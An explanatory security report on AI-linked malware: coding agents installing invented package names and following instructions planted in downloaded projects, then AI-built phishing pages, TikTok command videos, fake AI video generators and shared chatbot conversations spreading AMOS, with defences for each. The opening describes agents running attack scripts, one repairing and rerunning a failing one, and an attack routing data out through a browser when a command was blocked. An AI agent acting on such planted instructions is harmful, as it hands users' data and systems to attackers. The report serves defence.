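*Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can install a package without anyone glancing at its name. The user may also see little of what the agent does next. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, Gemini CLI and Cline read the planted instructions on their own after downloading the project, and Cline's default settings let it run Python programs without asking. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a follow-up question, but asking how to run the project was enough. In one case an agent repaired an error in the attack script and ran it again until it worked.

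Agents can also be more careful than a hurried person. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Cursor CLI, searched the web before most downloads and produced no wrong address in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of its runs, and it got the address right in all of those and none of the others.

A further experiment with three models in Cursor CLI produced 1,381 usable addresses. Of the addresses given after a web search, 93.4% were correct, compared with 0.9% of those given without one. The agents decided when to search, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough to justify requiring a search before any download, as Spira and colleagues recommend. That requirement would not have helped in Hertz's test, because the companies' own documentation named the unclaimed packages.

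### Defences at the moment of installation

An approved package list offers the broadest protection, because a made-up package name that isn't on the list produces an error even after an attacker registers it. Such a list would have blocked the packages from Lanyado, Hertz and PhantomRaven, unless a reviewer had approved one. This follows from how the list works, though nobody tested one in these cases. The company also has to block downloads from outside web addresses, and it needs separate rules for repositories and skills, which don't come from a package registry.

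A waiting period takes less work, because the installer refuses packages that are younger than, say, a week. Claude's package was available for less than a day, so even a one-day wait would have blocked it, along with the installations that Hertz saw within the first hour. But a delay only helps if someone finds the malware in the meantime. In March 2026, npm still offered 81 of the 88 later PhantomRaven packages, the newest of which were almost three weeks old. A delay also fails if the package loads code from the author's own server, since the author can change that code at any time without publishing a new version.

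Blocking installation scripts would have stopped both PhantomRaven and the Clerk-related package from sending data during installation, but malware can also run later.

An isolated environment limits the damage after a bad installation. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which separate them from the rest of the computer. Its developers replied to Spira and colleagues that the attack had stayed inside the container. The developers also accept that an attacker who controls an agent can take all the data the agent can reach. If the container holds a company's access keys, the attacker can therefore still steal them.

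Restricting outgoing connections helps only if it covers every route. ZeroClaw blocked the command that the test attack used to send data out, so the attack sent the user's chat through the web browser instead.

Asking a person to approve each installation is meant to restore the check that agents remove, but it may not work in practice. The npm tool npx asks for confirmation before it downloads a new package. Eriksen writes that "everyone" just agrees, and that nothing in the prompt distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool, though this is one researcher's impression rather than a measurement. A prompt that showed the package's age and publisher would give the person some basis for deciding.

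Registries can remove malicious packages or reserve risky names before anyone misuses them. PyPI's automatic checks led to the quick removal of Claude's package, but 15 systems had already run it. Eriksen's placeholder for react-codeshift shows that reserving a name works, but it depended on a volunteer noticing the name first. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms themselves register names that models are likely to invent and redirect them to the real project. They also suggest banning the reuse of existing repository names on GitHub, but this would interfere with the many legitimate copies that keep a project's name.

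Few companies have accepted the problem as theirs. ClawHub agreed that invented names are a supply chain risk and is considering reserved names and stricter checks at publication. Google passed the report by Spira and colleagues to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. GitHub said that the risk comes from the models and assistants, and that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said the findings fell outside their bug bounty programmes.

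## How is generative AI used in lures and fake sites that deliver malware?

The BSI classifies AI-assisted lures under faking an identity (R11) rather than placement. Reports about such lures often mix three roles of AI. An attacker can use AI to make the lure, such as an email, a copied website or a video. An AI product can be the bait, as when a fake download page offers a popular AI tool. An AI service can also deliver the lure, for example through a shared chatbot conversation with instructions to run a harmful command.

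Attackers rely on AI's ability to generate content only when they make lures. A fake download page needs no AI, and an attacker who shares a chatbot conversation benefits mainly from its trusted web address. Strictly speaking, only AI-made lures fit R11, which covers people using generative AI to impersonate someone.

### Lures made with AI

The clearest evidence concerns websites. Lovable is a service that builds a website from a written description and hosts it. According to Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* (2025), the email security company had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in emails every month since February 2025. Most of the campaigns it describes stole passwords, card details or cryptocurrency, but one from July 2025 delivered malware to German speakers:

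1. The victim received a German-language email that impersonated a German software company. It contained a link, or an attached web page that led to one.
2. The link passed through a redirection service, which attackers use to filter visitors and track downloads. It ended at a page built with Lovable that posed as a secure site for downloading an invoice.
3. When the victim clicked the download button, the page showed a password and a second button, which fetched an archive from the file-sharing service Dropbox.
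4. The archive contained a legitimate, signed program with a new name that made it look like an invoice. When the victim opened it, the program loaded a tampered file from the archive, which ran zgRAT, a remote access trojan (malware that lets an attacker control the computer).

Proofpoint gives no number of recipients or infections for this campaign. It later saw the same techniques used in English against other organisations. A password-stealing campaign that used Lovable in February 2025 sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations.

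The evidence of AI use is unusually good here because the fake download page was on Lovable's own domain, but it covers only that page, not the email or the malware. The attacker may not have needed to generate much, because anyone could copy and adapt a site made with a free Lovable account. Proofpoint found a template that impersonated the parcel company UPS and sent victims' card details to a Telegram channel.

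Proofpoint's researchers also tested Lovable. One or two prompts produced working phishing sites, and Lovable added deceptive wording that the researchers had not asked for. Proofpoint notes that attackers could always copy the code of an existing site, but building a convincing new one used to take time and skill. In May 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two phishing pages made with an AI website builder that did not verify its users' email addresses or phone numbers. Both pages linked to sites that steal passwords, so they are evidence that AI tools are used to build fake sites, but not that those sites deliver malware.

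The evidence for AI-made videos is weaker. In May 2025 Trend Micro, another security company, described a group of TikTok accounts that posted videos supposedly showing how to activate Windows, Microsoft Office, Spotify and the video editor CapCut. Viewers who followed the instructions opened PowerShell, a Windows tool for typing commands, and entered a line that downloaded a script. The script set the built-in virus scanner to ignore certain folders, then installed Vidar or StealC in one of them. Both are infostealers, malware that copies passwords and other valuable data and sends them to the attacker.

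One video had nearly 500,000 views and more than 20,000 likes. Trend Micro calls the videos "potentially" AI-generated because the voice sounded artificial and the videos were very similar, with only small differences in camera angle and download address. This suggests automation, but a template and an ordinary text-to-speech program could have produced much the same result.

The videos also helped the attacker avoid scanners, whether a person or AI made them. The harmful instruction was only spoken and shown on screen, so TikTok hosted no malicious code or link to detect.

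### AI products as bait

In *Text-to-Malware*, Ion, Joven and Gupta (2025) describe a campaign, active since at least mid-2024, that advertised AI video generators. The three work for Mandiant, Google's incident response company, which calls the group behind the campaign UNC6032 and links it to Vietnam. Most of the adverts ran on Facebook and a few on LinkedIn. They imitated real products such as Luma AI, Kling AI and Canva Dream Lab, and led to more than 30 fake websites.

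In the case Mandiant examined most closely, the victim clicked a Facebook advert for a fake Luma AI site. The site let visitors choose a function and ask for a video, then showed a loading bar and a download button. Every visitor got the same archive, whatever they had asked for. The file inside was a program with a video icon. Its name seemed to end in ".mp4", but a row of invisible characters after that pushed the real ending, ".exe", out of view.

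Opening the file unpacked the malware and displayed an error message meant to make the victim try again. The second attempt installed two backdoors, which give an attacker continuing access, and a tool for downloading more malware. One backdoor recorded keystrokes, and the other looked for 48 browser extensions, including password managers and cryptocurrency wallets.

None of these steps requires generative AI. The fake generator produced no content, and a web designer could have built the site by hand. The campaign relied on public interest in AI tools and on people expecting to download a file at the end.

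Ion and colleagues added up the reach of more than 120 of the adverts and got over 2.3 million users in the EU. They warn that this is not the number of victims. Meta, which owns Facebook, defines reach as its estimate of how many accounts saw an advert at least once. A person who saw two of the adverts may count twice in the total. Mandiant confirms that the group stole login details, card data and Facebook information from victims in several regions and industries, but does not say how many victims there were.

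### Chatbot conversations that carry the lure

ChatGPT and similar services let users publish a conversation at a public link. The page is on the provider's own domain and looks like any other chat, even though a stranger chose what to ask and what to share.

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* (2025) traces an infection of this kind. On 5 December 2025, the security company investigated an alert from a customer's Mac and at first found no phishing email or malicious installer. The victim had searched Google for a way to free up disk space. Two shared chatbot conversations, one on ChatGPT and one on xAI's Grok, appeared near the top of the results. The attacker had created both and manipulated the search ranking so that they would appear there.

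The victim opened the ChatGPT conversation and, following its advice, copied a command into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands. The command downloaded a script that asked for the system password, checked it in the background and used it to gain full control of the computer. The script then installed AMOS (Atomic macOS Stealer), which collects browser passwords, the contents of the Mac's password store and cryptocurrency wallets. If the victim had either of two wallet apps, the script replaced it with a fake that asked for the wallet's recovery phrase. A background process restarted AMOS within a second whenever it stopped.

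The command also triggered no warning for the victim. A Mac's Gatekeeper function warns users about suspicious apps, but it does not inspect commands typed or pasted into Terminal.

Huntress got similar poisoned results for several wordings of the same question, so this was a campaign rather than a single page. It describes one infection but does not give the total number of infections or explain how the attacker got the chatbots to output the harmful instructions. Unlike the developer in the BSI's placement example, the victim never asked the model anything.

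Attackers can use an AI product as bait and an AI service to spread the malware in the same attack. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) reports on people who searched for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A paid Google advert took them to a shared conversation on chatgpt.com that looked like an installation guide. This conversation also spread AMOS.

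Attackers continued to use the method in 2026 and moved to other chatbots. The news aggregator ThreatCluster lists a May report on Google adverts and shared Claude conversations that spread Mac malware. It also lists an August report by Huntress on a Google search for Claude that led to a different infostealer, MacSync.

### How well do these lures work?

| Case | Role of AI | Reported reach | Reported infections | Evidence that the attacker used AI |
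|---|---|---|---|---|
| German invoice campaign (July 2025) | Made the download page | None given | None given | Strong: the page was on Lovable's domain |
| TikTok videos (May 2025) | May have made the videos | Nearly 500,000 views for one video | None given | Weak: similar videos and an artificial-sounding voice |
| Fake video generators (2024–25) | Bait | 2.3 million EU users for about 120 adverts | Confirmed, but no number | None needed |
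| Shared conversations (December 2025) | Carrier | None given | One described | Strong: the pages were real chatbot conversations |

None of these investigations compared AI-made lures with human-made ones. To do that, researchers would have to randomly split people into two groups and send them messages that differ only in whether AI or a person wrote them. Investigators of real attacks see only the lure the attacker chose. Proofpoint's figures therefore show that criminals use Lovable a lot, but not that its pages deceive more people than handmade ones.

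Even a well-designed experiment would usually measure clicks, not infections. After clicking the fake Luma AI advert, a victim still had to request a video, download the archive, open it, run the file and run it a second time. If, for illustration, half the visitors gave up at each of these five steps, only about 3% of those who clicked would end up with the malware, and security software might stop some of those infections. Nobody has published the real drop-out rates. A better-written advert might bring in more visitors without changing any of the later steps. The TikTok videos have no click rate, because viewers typed the command themselves.

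Figures for a type of malware don't show how much of it is delivered with the help of generative AI either. According to Sophos' *Why AMOS matters*, AMOS accounted for almost half of the reports about Mac infostealers among the security company's customers over three months. But that share covers every route by which AMOS reaches a computer. Criminals can rent AMOS as a service, and they were spreading it by 2023, long before the shared conversations that Huntress found.

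It is also hard to prove afterwards that AI wrote something. A fluent email may come from a language model, a professional translator or a criminal who writes well, and an attacker can edit the text before sending it. The strong cases in the table are based on where the page was hosted, not on its style. An AI provider can often find out more, because it can compare accounts, prompts and published pages. When Proofpoint reported its findings, Lovable matched them with a group of phishing sites its staff had already discovered and with some new ones.

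### The BSI's 2024 assessment

The BSI assessed AI's influence on cyber threats in a paper dated 30 April 2024, according to *KI-gestützte Cyberangriffe und Verteidigungsstrategien* (2024), a factsheet from Baden-Württemberg's cybersecurity agency, CSBW. The technology news site heise online, which saw the paper in advance, reported that the BSI wrote that AI made phishing attempts of "unprecedented quality" possible, so looking for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing was no longer enough to detect them. BSI President Claudia Plattner did not expect significant breakthroughs in language models in the near future, and the paper described AI agents that could break into any system on their own as unlikely in that period.

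The advice not to rely on spelling mistakes to spot a lure still applies. None of the lures described here depended on the victim overlooking bad grammar, and the most convincing one was on chatgpt.com.

But better phishing texts don't necessarily lead to many more infections. In August 2025 Proofpoint wrote that emails and scripts generated by language models had "so far had little impact" on the threats it saw, and that tools such as website builders mattered more. This is one company's judgement and is more than a year old. According to BSI slides from November 2025, published by Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, AI allows attackers to distribute malware at scale through high-quality, personalised deception. The slides do not describe how often attackers succeed.

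The BSI's forecast about AI agents now looks wrong. According to the BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), AI agents write phishing emails, find security holes, develop code to exploit them and combine several holes into new attacks. Partly because of this, the BSI raised its overall rating from "tense" to "tense to critical".

The best available hint about email comes from the same report, BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), which covers the year to June 2026. In that period, the number of new malware variants spread by email fell by 20%, while attacks that exploit security holes rose by 48%. The BSI concludes that attackers are moving away from email and towards systems they can reach directly over the internet.

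This makes it unlikely that AI-written emails have caused a large increase in new malware in Germany, but it doesn't show that lures are harmless. The BSI counted variants, and a single variant can infect one computer or thousands. A count of email malware also leaves out lures on TikTok, Facebook and Google. If attackers are moving to those platforms, the email figure would fall even if the total number of lures stayed the same or grew.

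### Defences that don't depend on recognising AI

A company can block programs it has not approved, which would have stopped the fake video file at the first double-click. The German invoice campaign is harder to block because the victim opened a legitimate program with a valid signature. A rule that trusts every signed program would have let it run, so the company needs a list of specific approved programs and should also control which additional files they load.

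Blocking unapproved programs is less effective against pasted commands, at least at first, because PowerShell and Terminal come with the computer. Companies can switch these tools off for staff who don't need them, and give staff everyday accounts without administrator rights. The TikTok script needed such rights to change the virus scanner's settings, and AMOS used the victim's password to get them. Without those rights, AMOS could still have stolen some of the user's own data, but it would have been easier to remove.

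If a command does run, Huntress recommends watching for signs such as a script that prompts for the user's password or checks it in the background, or a hidden program in the user's home folder. Trend Micro advises companies to monitor unusual PowerShell use. These signs are the same whether a person or a model wrote the lure, but they appear only after the attack has begun, and an infostealer may need very little time to steal data.

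Huntress also tells users never to run commands from unfamiliar sources, even when they seem trustworthy. This advice is hard to follow when the source is a chatbot they use every day. A clearer rule would be that users shouldn't paste a command they don't understand, wherever it comes from, and should be suspicious if it then asks for a password.

Web filters can block some malicious pages made with site builders. Proofpoint suggests that organisations consider allowing frequently abused services only where staff need them. This would have blocked the fake invoice page, which used Lovable's standard domain. However, paying customers can put a Lovable site on their own domain, which a simple filter would miss. Few companies will want to block chatgpt.com altogether, but some may be able to block the addresses of shared conversations.

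Providers can remove lures for everyone at once. Lovable took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. In July 2025 it also began checking prompts as users enter them and scanning published sites every day. It has not published figures on how well these measures work. The page in the German campaign dates from 22 July, so the new checks either missed it or had not yet started.

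The Facebook campaign shows how fast removal has to be. Meta had found and removed many of the adverts, accounts and domains before Mandiant contacted it, but the group kept registering new domains and often advertised them within days. Most adverts ran briefly, but one reached about 270,000 accounts in the EU from 7 to 9 December 2024, and another reached 124,000 in two days. To prevent most of that exposure, Meta would have had to block the adverts before they appeared, for instance by checking new advertisers and newly registered domains more strictly.

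The AI provider controls the page where a shared conversation appears, while the search engine determines who finds it. The provider could scan conversations for terminal commands before publishing them, keep them out of search results, or state prominently that another user created the page. Huntress does not report whether OpenAI or xAI took any of these steps.
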